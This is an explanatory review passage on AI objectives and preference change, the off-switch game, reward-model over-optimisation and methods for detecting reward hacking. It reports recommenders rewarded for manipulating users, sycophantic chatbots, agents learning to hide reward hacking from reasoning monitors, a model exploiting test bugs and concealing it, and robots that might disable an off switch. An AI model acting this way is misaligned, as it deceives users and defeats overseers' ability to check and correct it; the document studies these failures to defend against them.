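| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set they choose |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to hold | Help only where none of them rates the result below having no agent |

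The real-time objective can reward an agent for changing what a person wants, even though it seems fair to have each moment judged by the person living through it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom a recommender system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob's original self rates an exposure at −100. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further exposure at +100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so the best policy under this objective is to convert him. Their Theorem 1 extends this to a broader class of cases in which an action can permanently switch the person from one reward function to another. If the average reward per step after the switch is higher than the best average without it, an agent that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

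Under the final objective, converting Bob is best even over a single step, because his original evaluation doesn't count. The argument for this objective is that people often judge better in hindsight. However, we can't tell from a high score at the end whether Bob has learned something or the agent has manipulated him.

The initial objective can still give the agent a motive to influence Bob, even though later changes in his wishes cannot change how the agent is scored. If Bob starts as his original self, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy keeps him one, and converts him again if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining the agent on Bob's current wishes may not end it, because by then he may ask the agent to continue.

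The initial objective can even lead an agent to push a person away from the wishes they started with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would dislike being one. The best policy by his initial wishes is to motivate him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though he then rates every further step at −10.

The natural shifts reward does not protect Derek either, because he would have had the same ambition without the agent. It also gives the agent no credit for helping a person develop better wishes than she would have reached alone, which is often the purpose of a tutor or therapist. The constrained objective rules out all influence, but in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples the agent can then only do nothing. Designers who adopt a privileged reward must decide in advance which version of Alice is right, and even a correct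 choice can produce Derek's result.

A myopic agent cannot plan a long campaign to change someone's mind, but it can still choose kinds of influence that increase reward immediately. Clickbait gives a user more reward on the step where she clicks and less afterwards, as she loses trust in the recommendations. An agent that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait every time. An agent with a longer horizon takes the lost trust into account, which was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also makes slower kinds of influence possible and gives them time to become worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues therefore conclude that no choice of horizon reliably removes the problem.

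### What common training methods reward

Developers rarely choose among these objectives explicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that the choice is implicit in the training method, because when a person gives feedback determines which of her wishes the agent serves. Reinforcement learning typically rewards a recommender for each click as it happens, which is close to the real-time objective. The recommender can increase its reward by shifting users towards tastes that produce more clicks.

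The standard way to train chatbots on human feedback is to have people compare finished answers, so that the chatbot learns to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues liken this method to the final objective because the raters judge an answer after it has affected them. Flattering the raters, sounding authoritative or omitting awkward facts can improve an answer's rating.

Lock-in can arise when developers learn a model of someone's preferences and then train an agent to satisfy the modeled preferences over long conversations. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built this way for Charlie, who at the time endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging these patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

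These arguments are about incentives, and the matches between methods and objectives depend on simplifying assumptions. They show which behaviour a method would reward if the agent found it, but do not measure how often deployed agents behave that way. Carroll and colleagues point to sycophantic chatbots and clickbait as existing examples that fit the analysis.

### A cautious criterion and its cost

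ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' attempt to allow good influence without having to define which influence is legitimate. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total reward of policy π as judged by R_θ, and let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ

Whatever the person comes to want, she will rate the agent's policy at least as highly as having no agent. If several policies pass this test, the agent must choose one that is Pareto efficient among them, meaning no other passing policy is better according to some θ and at least as good according to all the rest.

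For the traveller, a cheaper seat on the same Thursday flight would easily pass the test. Every policy that exposes Bob to conspiracy theories fails by his original standards, so the recommender can only leave him alone. That is a good result for Bob, but the same test can block useful help because it counts every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, including states that only manipulation would produce. For example, a version of Bob who would exist only if the recommender misled him could veto offering him a careful rebuttal of a conspiracy theory.

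Carroll and colleagues accept that in many settings, doing nothing may be the only policy that meets their criterion. They suggest that developers in such settings consider whether to build the system at all. The criterion also depends on "doing nothing" having a clear meaning. For a new recommender, it might mean not releasing the product, but for an assistant that already handles someone's bills, stopping work could be one of its most harmful options.

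### Objections to preferences and to caution

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to using preferences as the target. People construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, so a preference is often a provisional conclusion. It may change because someone learns a fact, thinks harder, adapts to having few options or deliberately cultivates a new taste, or it may drift. When learning or reflection causes the change, an agent could aim at what the person would want if she were better informed. But when a preference drifts or someone deliberately changes her values, Tan and colleagues see no sense in which the later preference is more informed than the earlier one. Adding up the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves doesn't resolve this, because somebody still has to decide how much weight each self gets.

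Their alternative is to align an agent with standards suited to its role. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, as agreed on by the people affected. The proposal resembles agency law's standard of reasonable interpretation. Such a standard could, for example, require Alice's assistant to remind her once of her earlier request and then place the order. But people who disagree about which of Alice's wishes should prevail will probably also disagree about the standard, so the proposal changes who settles the question and how, but does not answer it.

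The objection has less force for narrow tasks. Tan and colleagues accept that a single reward function can work where people are willing to trade their values off against one another, and travel planning is one of their examples. A traveller can say roughly how much she would pay to avoid a day's delay, but Alice may have no rate at which she would trade her health for her freedom to change her mind.

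Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing in real situations, because doing nothing always passes the test. But passing the test is not enough, because the Pareto condition rules out inaction whenever another passing policy is better for one version of the person and worse for none. The objection therefore depends on how often such a policy exists, which Kanwal and Tran do not measure. Their conclusion is still plausible for long-term assistants, since the more ways a person could change, the more possible versions of her can veto an action.

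They would let the agent pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within five constraints. It must not set her short-term wants against her long-term commitments, and at the end of the period she should endorse how things went. It must not increase her factual errors. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open. The fifth constraint limits influence by comparing her expected preferences under the agent's policy with those under a baseline policy. The gap between the two, Δₜ at step t, must satisfy

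Δₜ ≤ δ for every t, and Σ Δₜ ≤ B

so δ caps how far her preferences may depart from the baseline at any step and B caps the total over time. For Alice, this would restrict how far the assistant could soothe her worries about fast food. The endorsement constraint needs this protection, because on its own it would share the weakness of the final objective: an agent could obtain her approval by changing her.

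Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure the gap, what δ and B should be, and which baseline to use. For a teaching system, the baseline might be a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person is already on a harmful path, as in addiction. Their framework lets an agent do more than ParetoUD does, but designers must first make the value judgements that ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

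### The value of asking

An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can also ask her. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when this is worthwhile, using a robot with an off switch that a human can press. The robot can act without asking her, turn itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her to allow it or press the switch. Let U be the value of the action to the human, where turning the robot off has value 0. She knows U but cannot write it down for the robot. The robot aims to maximise U but has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

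Acting immediately is worth E[U] on average and turning itself off is worth 0, so without asking the robot can expect the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Every loss becomes 0, and the expected value is E[max(U, 0)]. The value of asking is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain from waiting can never be negative, because max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0. It is zero if the robot is sure whether the action is good or bad, and positive if both are possible. A robot that would otherwise have acted avoids the losses from bad actions, and one that would otherwise have done nothing gets the benefits of good ones. The human's response is valuable only because it depends on U. If the robot assumed the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of acting and doing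 nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed the game to study uncertainty about goals, but a robot can also be uncertain about U because its facts are old. They note that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could choose a disastrous action if it lacked a key fact that she had. The traveller's agent with the full goal and old facts is in this position, and would benefit from asking if it were unsure of its facts. The fare-only agent has no reason to ask, because it counts the $180 saving as a gain whatever the traveller would answer.

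### When to ask about an old instruction

Suppose a principal has requested an action that is worth +10 if she still wants it and −20 if she does not. Asking her is worth −2, because it takes time and interrupts her. The chance p that she still wants it starts at 100% and falls by five percentage points a day. The penalty for asking and the passage of time are additions to the original game.

Acting without asking is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20. Asking is worth 10p before its cost, because she stops the action if she no longer wants it. As long as acting beats doing nothing, which is the case while p is above two-thirds, asking gains

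10p − (30p − 20) = 20(1 − p)

This gain is exactly 2 on day 2, which only covers the cost. On day 3 it is 3, so asking pays.

| Day | p | Act without asking | Ask, after the cost | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.65 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.25 | −12.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.15 | −15.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

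From day 7, an agent that cannot ask should do nothing, so the gain from asking becomes 10p, the expected value of an action she may still want. Until day 15, this gain outweighs the burden of interrupting her. After that, she is too unlikely to still want the action for asking to be worthwhile.

These dates depend on the invented figures. If p fell each day by 5% of its current value instead, asking would still be worthwhile from day 3 but would remain so until day 31. If the loss from an unwanted action were 200 instead of 20, asking would be worthwhile from day 1.

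An agent that never discounts its old information keeps p at 1, so it calculates the gain from asking as 20(1 − 1) = 0 every day and never asks, however little trouble asking would be. On day 10 it expects to gain 10 by acting, but the true expectation is a loss of 5, and asking would have been worth 3. Telling it to ask when in doubt has no effect, because it treats its old information as certain. It needs to estimate how fast each kind of information goes out of date and to detect how much time has passed, which language models may or may not do.

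Discounting too much also loses value. An agent that sets p at 0.75 from the first day asks about a fresh request and gets 8 instead of a certain 10. An agent that sets p at 0.15 neither asks nor acts, and loses the whole 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy signal of what the human wants, and found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. The loss from exaggerated uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from.

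### Principals who make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that the principal always answers correctly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the game to a human who errs with any given probability. The robot then needs five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. Writing g for her chance of allowing a wanted action and b for her chance of stopping an unwanted one, asking in the example is worth

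10pg − 20(1 − p)(1 − b) − 2

If she is wrong 10% of the time in both cases, asking is worthwhile from day 4 to day 12 instead of day 3 to day 15. Asking remains worthwhile at the highest error rates around day 7, when acting and doing nothing are almost equally good and the agent has little to lose by relying on her. If she approves everything, g is 1 and b is 0, and asking is always 2 worse than acting without asking. Experiments are needed to find out how closely real users resemble her.

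Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model in which a human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β at 5, she would wrongly refuse the wanted action about 12% of the time but wrongly allow the unwanted one only about 2% of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of asking, before any cost, is

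σ² × (average slope of her approval probability) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

The slope measures how strongly her approval responds to U. Asking is therefore most valuable when the robot is very uncertain and her answers reflect what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

An agent is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch. The same reasoning is dangerous in an agent that is wrongly certain. If it has no doubt about U and thinks the human might err, it calculates a negative value for asking, even when asking takes no time or effort. An agent that never discounts old information would then have a reason to avoid asking the person who could correct it.

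### Delays and gaps in what the principal knows

The principal may lose the opportunity if she replies too slowly. If the offer has a chance q of expiring before she replies, asking is worth 10p(1 − q) − 2. On day 3, asking is worthwhile only if q is below about 12%. By day 6 the threshold rises to about 57%, because acting without her has become much riskier. An agent facing a deadline should therefore ask early, while there is still time to wait for a reply.

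The principal's answer also starts to go out of date as soon as she gives it. If it does so as fast as the original request did, a three-day-old approval justifies asking again. In some settings, nobody could answer in time. Wängberg and colleagues mention trading in milliseconds, where a person cannot process the data fast enough to decide well. The principal can then only set rules in advance, and those rules can also go out of date.

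Both models assume that the human knows what the action is worth to her, but she may lack a fact that the agent has. If the airline has cancelled the Thursday flight and the traveller hasn't heard, she may refuse a change to Wednesday that she would otherwise welcome. In Wängberg and colleagues' terms, this lowers her chance of allowing a wanted action. If the agent bypassed her, it would lose what only she knows, such as whether she can leave work a day early. Stating the cancellation in the question lets her use both the agent's knowledge and her own.

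The agent may also be able to find out what it needs without asking her. A pre-action check tests, immediately before an action takes effect, whether the facts or permission behind it still hold. If looking at a calendar carries a penalty of 0.5 and reliably shows whether the request stands, it is worthwhile from day 1, when its gain is 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that their conclusions about deference assume the human's response is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might prefer to disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

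### Questions that influence the answer

The human in the off-switch game has one fixed U, which her answer reveals, but Alice has no such fixed value. If the assistant asks her while she is hungry, it learns what she wants at that moment, and the game offers no reason to prefer that answer to her earlier instruction. Asking can resolve doubt about what she wants now, but not about whether her present or earlier wishes should count.

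The wording of a question may also change the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Suppose a leading question on day 6 of the example makes the principal approve an unwanted action half the time. Asking is then worth 7 − 3 − 2 = 2 instead of 5. An agent trained to obtain approval would still score better with the leading question, because the principal says yes more often.

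## Experiments on over-optimised proxies

An agent trained to obtain approval has approval as its proxy. When developers train a chatbot on people's comparisons of answers, the proxy is usually the score from a second network, the reward model, trained to predict which answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. By 2022, researchers had often seen answers get worse when this training went on too long, but they had rarely measured the effect carefully because that required fresh human ratings at every stage.

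### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense of human raters by using a reward model in their place. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts in training), and its scores counted as the true reward. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

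In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. For both methods they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the initial policy, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of answers, and defined d as its square root. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 0 when n is 1 and about 2.4 when n is 1,000. The gold score followed the curve

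R(d) = d(α − βd)

where zero is the initial policy's average score. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the gains. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score reaches 1.6 at d = 2, peaks at 2.5 at d = 5, falls back to 1.6 at d = 8 and returns to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the answers are worse than before anyone optimised them.

With these invented coefficients, best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach the peak, so in practice the gold score would keep rising with n. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the initial policy, and its gold score followed a similar curve, d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and used it to successfully predict the scores up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to existing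 data would be.

If the proxy differed from the gold score only by independent, normally distributed noise, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional case, a higher proxy score would still predict a higher gold score. Because the gold score fell instead, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart failure also contributes.

The gold model never changes, so the curve describes a principal whose wishes stay the same. Suppose developers stop at d = 5, the peak when α is 1, and people's wishes then shift so that the proxy matches them less closely and α falls to 0.4. The peak moves to d = 2, where the score is only 0.4, and the policy at d = 5 now scores −0.5, which is worse than the system the developers started with. They cannot detect this from the proxy score, which stays the same because neither the proxy nor the policy has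 changed.

### Sudden changes in more capable agents

A developer who has measured the first part of a smooth curve can estimate where it turns down. Earlier in 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found cases where the downturn came with much less warning. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling cars, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward.

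In one task, the agent controls a car waiting to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. An agent with a small network merges, which slows the highway traffic slightly. An agent with a larger network stops the car on the ramp, which can raise the average speed. Suppose that ten cars travel at 50 km/h after a merge. If one stays on the ramp and the other nine travel at 60 km/h, the average rises to 54 km/h, but the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

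Five of the nine proxies reduced the true reward. For four of those five, the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the Atari game, however, one proxy rewarded survival with as little shooting as possible, and larger networks generally scored better on the true reward as well. In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward remained positively correlated even where hacking occurred, so a positive correlation was not enough to make a proxy safe.

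Besides increasing model size, Pan and colleagues made the traffic agent more capable by giving it finer control over acceleration. The proxy score stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. A proxy that was safe with last year's model can therefore become unsafe after an upgrade, even if the principal and her circumstances stay the same. Repeating the old safety test with the new model could reveal this, but extrapolating from the results of smaller models might miss it.

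Gao and colleagues found that policy size had less effect. Their models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The tasks may explain the difference. Both language models could already write reasonable answers before optimisation began, whereas Pan and colleagues' agents had to discover how to drive or manage a pandemic, and the larger ones found strategies that the smaller ones did not. Gao and colleagues also compared only two policy sizes, which is too few to rule out a threshold.

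### A habit that outlasts its purpose

An agent can acquire a proxy even when the developers reward exactly what they want. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents to collect apples on a grid while monsters chased them. Each apple earned one point and each collision with a monster lost one. Shields earned nothing, but a monster that hit a shielded agent disappeared along with the shield. The best strategy was to collect shields while there were monsters and apples once the monsters were gone.

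Shah and colleagues trained one agent in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present, and then tested it for 200 steps. In the longer test, trained agents often destroyed every monster. The agent from the short episodes kept collecting shields afterwards, and so gathered fewer apples than an agent trained in 200-step episodes. An agent trained in 100-step episodes had encountered grids without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained in 200-step episodes.

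The agent could see the whole grid, so its information was up to date. Collecting shields had been a good proxy for earning points while monsters were around, but the agent kept collecting them after the monsters were gone. It therefore resembles the travel agent with a partial goal and current facts, and refreshing its information would not help. Varied training did help, but developers have to think of the relevant variation beforehand. For example, a booking agent trained only on holidays might never have encountered a trip with a fixed deadline.

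Asking questions can become a similar habit. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about sums, each with two unknown values for the model to ask about. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" before giving the answer. A question from an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent is uncertain, and an agent with the opposite training might fail to ask when it should.

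Continued learning can correct such a habit if the damage is reversible. In another grid, an agent earned points by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left. At first it cut down almost all of them. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to leave enough standing. When Shah and colleagues changed the grid so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, the agent still cut down every tree, and further learning could not bring them back.

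### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

To catch sudden changes, Pan and colleagues proposed comparing each new agent with a trusted policy, one that people have checked and found acceptable, though not necessarily the best. They used small or medium-sized networks as trusted policies. Their method runs the new agent several times. At regular points, it measures the distance between the probabilities that the agent gives to each possible action and those that the trusted policy would give in the same situation. It combines these distances into one score and flags the agent if the score exceeds a threshold.

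One of the distances they tried is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For probabilities P and Q with average M, it is

½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

which is zero when the two policies would act identically and largest when they would never choose the same action. Pan and colleagues also tried the Hellinger distance, another measure of the same kind. They combined the distances either by averaging them or by taking their range over the run.

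The researchers tested the detectors on 74 policies, 38 of which one researcher had labelled problematic based on their true reward. The percentages below are the chance that a detector scores a random problematic policy higher than a random acceptable one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|
| Merging: wrong weights | 81.0% | 76.2% |
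| Merging: speed measured only near the ramp | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging: speed instead of commute time | 52.7% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: wrong weights | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic: political cost left out | 45.2% | 88.1% |

No detector worked well on every task. In the pandemic task, the detector based on averaging did worse than guessing, while the one based on the range did well, perhaps because the problematic policies differed sharply from the trusted one on only a few days. Developers would have to choose a detector without knowing which kind of failure to expect. The pandemic results also come from only six problematic and seven acceptable policies.

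An outdated trusted policy could make the method misleading. Suppose somebody approved a fare-only booking agent in January, when the traveller's dates were flexible. In March it would still move her flight from Thursday to Monday to save $180. A new fare-only agent would do the same, so the distance between them would be zero. An agent that kept the Thursday flight would differ as much as possible from the trusted policy, and the detector would flag it. The method can detect an outdated proxy only if somebody has rechecked the trusted policy since the circumstances changed.

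### Using a second evaluator

Developers can also run a test based on the gold model. They set aside a second evaluator, such as a larger reward model or a panel of people, and never train the agent on its scores. At intervals during training, they score a sample of the agent's work with both the proxy and the second evaluator. If the proxy score keeps rising while the other falls, they stop and investigate. Unlike the comparison with a trusted policy, this test does not penalise an agent for finding a new strategy that is actually better.

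The second evaluator may have flaws too. *Correlated Proxies* also used a large reward model as the true reward in its chatbot experiment. The researchers did not train a chatbot directly on that model as a benchmark, because they had found that enough optimisation could exploit the large model too. Such an evaluator therefore remains useful only while it is kept out of training, and choosing among many versions of an agent by the evaluator's score also optimises against it to some extent.

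*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer detectors, some of which examine the reward model instead of the agent. Evaluator Stress Tests make controlled changes to an answer's formatting and to its meaning, then compare how each affects the score. If the reward model responds mainly to formatting, a rising score probably does not reflect better answers. Another method, which needs less computation, monitors the size of the signals in the language model's last layer. A sharp fall suggests that the model's answers no longer depend on the user's prompt and instead follow a template that scores well.

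These methods differ in what they could reveal about an outdated proxy. A second evaluator trained on January's comparisons would probably still agree with January's proxy in March. A stress test would not help much either, because an answer's meaning can be right by the old standard but wrong by the new one. The signal in the last layer might reveal an agent that ignores news of the operation in its prompt, but it would not reveal an agent whose prompt still says the dates are flexible.

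New human comparisons would be more informative. Suppose a reward model agreed with people on 75% of comparisons in January. If developers collect 400 new ones in March, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a fall to 65% would be clear. This check needs far less data than training a replacement, since Gao and colleagues' reward models did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. But it measures average agreement across many people, so the result would hardly change if one traveller's needs changed because his father fell ill.

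### Reading transcripts

Reviewers, who can be people or other language models, read an agent's transcript to see how it reached its score on the proxy. The transcript includes the agent's actions, the results its tools returned and, where the developer makes it available, the reasoning the model wrote before acting. Reviewers look for steps that raised the score without doing the task, such as editing a test so that faulty code passes.

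According to Wang and colleagues, language models miss some subtle exploits when they review transcripts one at a time, but find them when they compare a group of honest and suspicious transcripts. Reading agents' written reasoning also caught more reward hacking in coding tasks than reading their actions alone. When developers used the monitor's findings in training, the monitor became part of the proxy, and that advantage shrank because some agents learned to keep hacking without mentioning it in their reasoning.

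Two recent methods try to get around this. In the first, developers ask the model for a separate report after the task and reward the report only for honesty, so that admitting a hack does not lower the task score. Wang and colleagues write that models then reliably admitted their hacks. In the second, a simple classifier uses the model's internal signals during writing to estimate the probability of reward hacking, regardless of what the model writes. Wang and colleagues add that automated auditing of such signals remains difficult, and that AI auditors struggled to turn many small anomalies into a correct account of what a model was doing.

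In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found so much cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not reliably measure the model's ability. METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and then tried to conceal what it had done.

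METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The trade magazine R&D World gives the three estimates.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
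|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

The way evaluators score cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten eight-hour tasks, completes four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluators discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is below eight hours under the first rule and above eight hours under the other two.

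METR considers none of its estimates robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed data from some of the most informative tasks, and the highest estimate lies far beyond the range in which the tests are reliable. For a principal who wants to know how often she can rely on the work, counting cheating as failure is the most sensible rule. But it may understate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly.

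The comparison with other models is also limited because METR could report only the cheating it detected, and the detected rate can rise with better access for reviewers as well as with more cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post because METR had received sensitive information for the evaluation. Readers therefore cannot tell whether METR left anything out, though this is no reason to doubt a finding so unflattering to OpenAI.

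An agent can follow an outdated proxy without cheating. A transcript of the traveller's rebooking would show that the agent searched for flights, found a saving of $180 and changed the ticket as instructed. An honest report would describe the same steps, and a classifier trained on known hacks would probably not flag them. A human reviewer might still notice that the agent had read a message about the operation and not acted on it. If the message never reached the agent, the reviewer would have to compare the transcript with the traveller's present circumstances, which takes some of the effort that the agent was meant to save.

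### Penalising departure from a reference policy

Developers can also restrain an agent during training by subtracting a penalty from the proxy score when the agent moves away from a reference policy. For chatbots, the reference is usually the model before it was optimised, and the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence between the two. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy. It acted like stopping earlier, which made its role similar to that of Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, although Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend on their training settings.

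Wang and colleagues point out that the KL divergence does not reflect whether a change is good or bad. A model can adopt a flattering tone with only a small increase in the divergence, and over-optimisation regularly occurs even under strict limits on it.

*Correlated Proxies* offers a different penalty and a guarantee to go with it. The reference serves as the base policy in its definition of reward hacking, so the proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward under it. Let G be the true reward that a new policy gains over the reference, and P the gain in the proxy, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

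G ≥ (1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

provided the new policy does nothing that the reference policy never does. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. With r = 0.8, P = 1.5 and χ² = 4, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.38. The guarantee weakens as the correlation falls or as the agent moves further away.

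Unlike the usual penalty, this one covers the situations an agent brings about as well as the actions it chooses. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each decision stayed close to the reference in its actions, yet over time the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. This problem affects agents that take many actions in succession, but not one-step chatbots.

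Second, χ² grows much faster than the KL divergence when an agent does something that the reference policy rarely does. Suppose an agent spends 10% of its time on an action that takes up 1% of the reference policy's time. If the reference policy spent only 0.01% of its time on that action, the action's contribution to the KL divergence would triple, from about 0.23 to 0.69, while its contribution to χ² would rise from 1 to 100.

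*Correlated Proxies* tested both penalties in five environments, four of which appear below. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, so higher is better. The traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Training method | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
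| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than the reference policy. The KL penalty prevented most of that loss but brought essentially no gain over the reference in the pandemic and insulin tasks. The χ² penalty improved on the reference everywhere and came close to training on the true reward in the insulin task. Its advantage for the chatbot was smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which a principal who cannot observe the true reward would struggle to find. The theory suggests a strength, but calculating it requires the correlation r.

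A penalty for departing from a reference policy can hold an agent to outdated behaviour, and it does not detect reward hacking. If the reference is January's booking policy, which almost always accepted a cheaper flight, an agent that learns to refuse the Monday flight incurs the penalty. The definition of reward hacking has a similar weakness, because its only test is whether the agent does worse than the reference policy. If changed circumstances have made the reference policy harmful, an agent that does equal harm is not reward hacking by this definition.

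The correlation can also go out of date. If r has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 since the developers measured it, the calculation above guarantees only that the true reward has not dropped by more than about 0.46 standard deviations. The developers would still believe they had a guaranteed gain of 0.38. To find the error, they would need new information about the true reward.

A developer must also decide how far an agent may move. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) relate this limit to the amount of human feedback. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, they find that the best attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as

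√(min{log M, K})

The number of comparisons limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in the paper's model, give no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the compared answers, and the expected quality of the best of many random answers rises very slowly with their number. Raising K well above log M therefore adds little and risks over-optimisation.

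Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to distinguish the two logarithmic formulas. Under both, extra feedback brings rapidly diminishing returns. If the constants in the theory are ignored, 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would justify only about twice the divergence.

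The formula counts every comparison equally, because the gold model's preferences never change. Suppose people's wishes changed completely after the first 299,400 of 300,000 comparisons, so that only the last 600 reflect what they want now. A developer who counted all 300,000 would allow about twice the divergence that the last 600 support, and the agent would use the extra divergence to pursue the old wishes more strongly. If the change were smaller, the older comparisons would still be partly informative. Recording the date of each comparison would let the developer give older ones less weight, but deciding how much less requires an estimate of how quickly people's wishes change.

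## Experiments on outdated facts about the user

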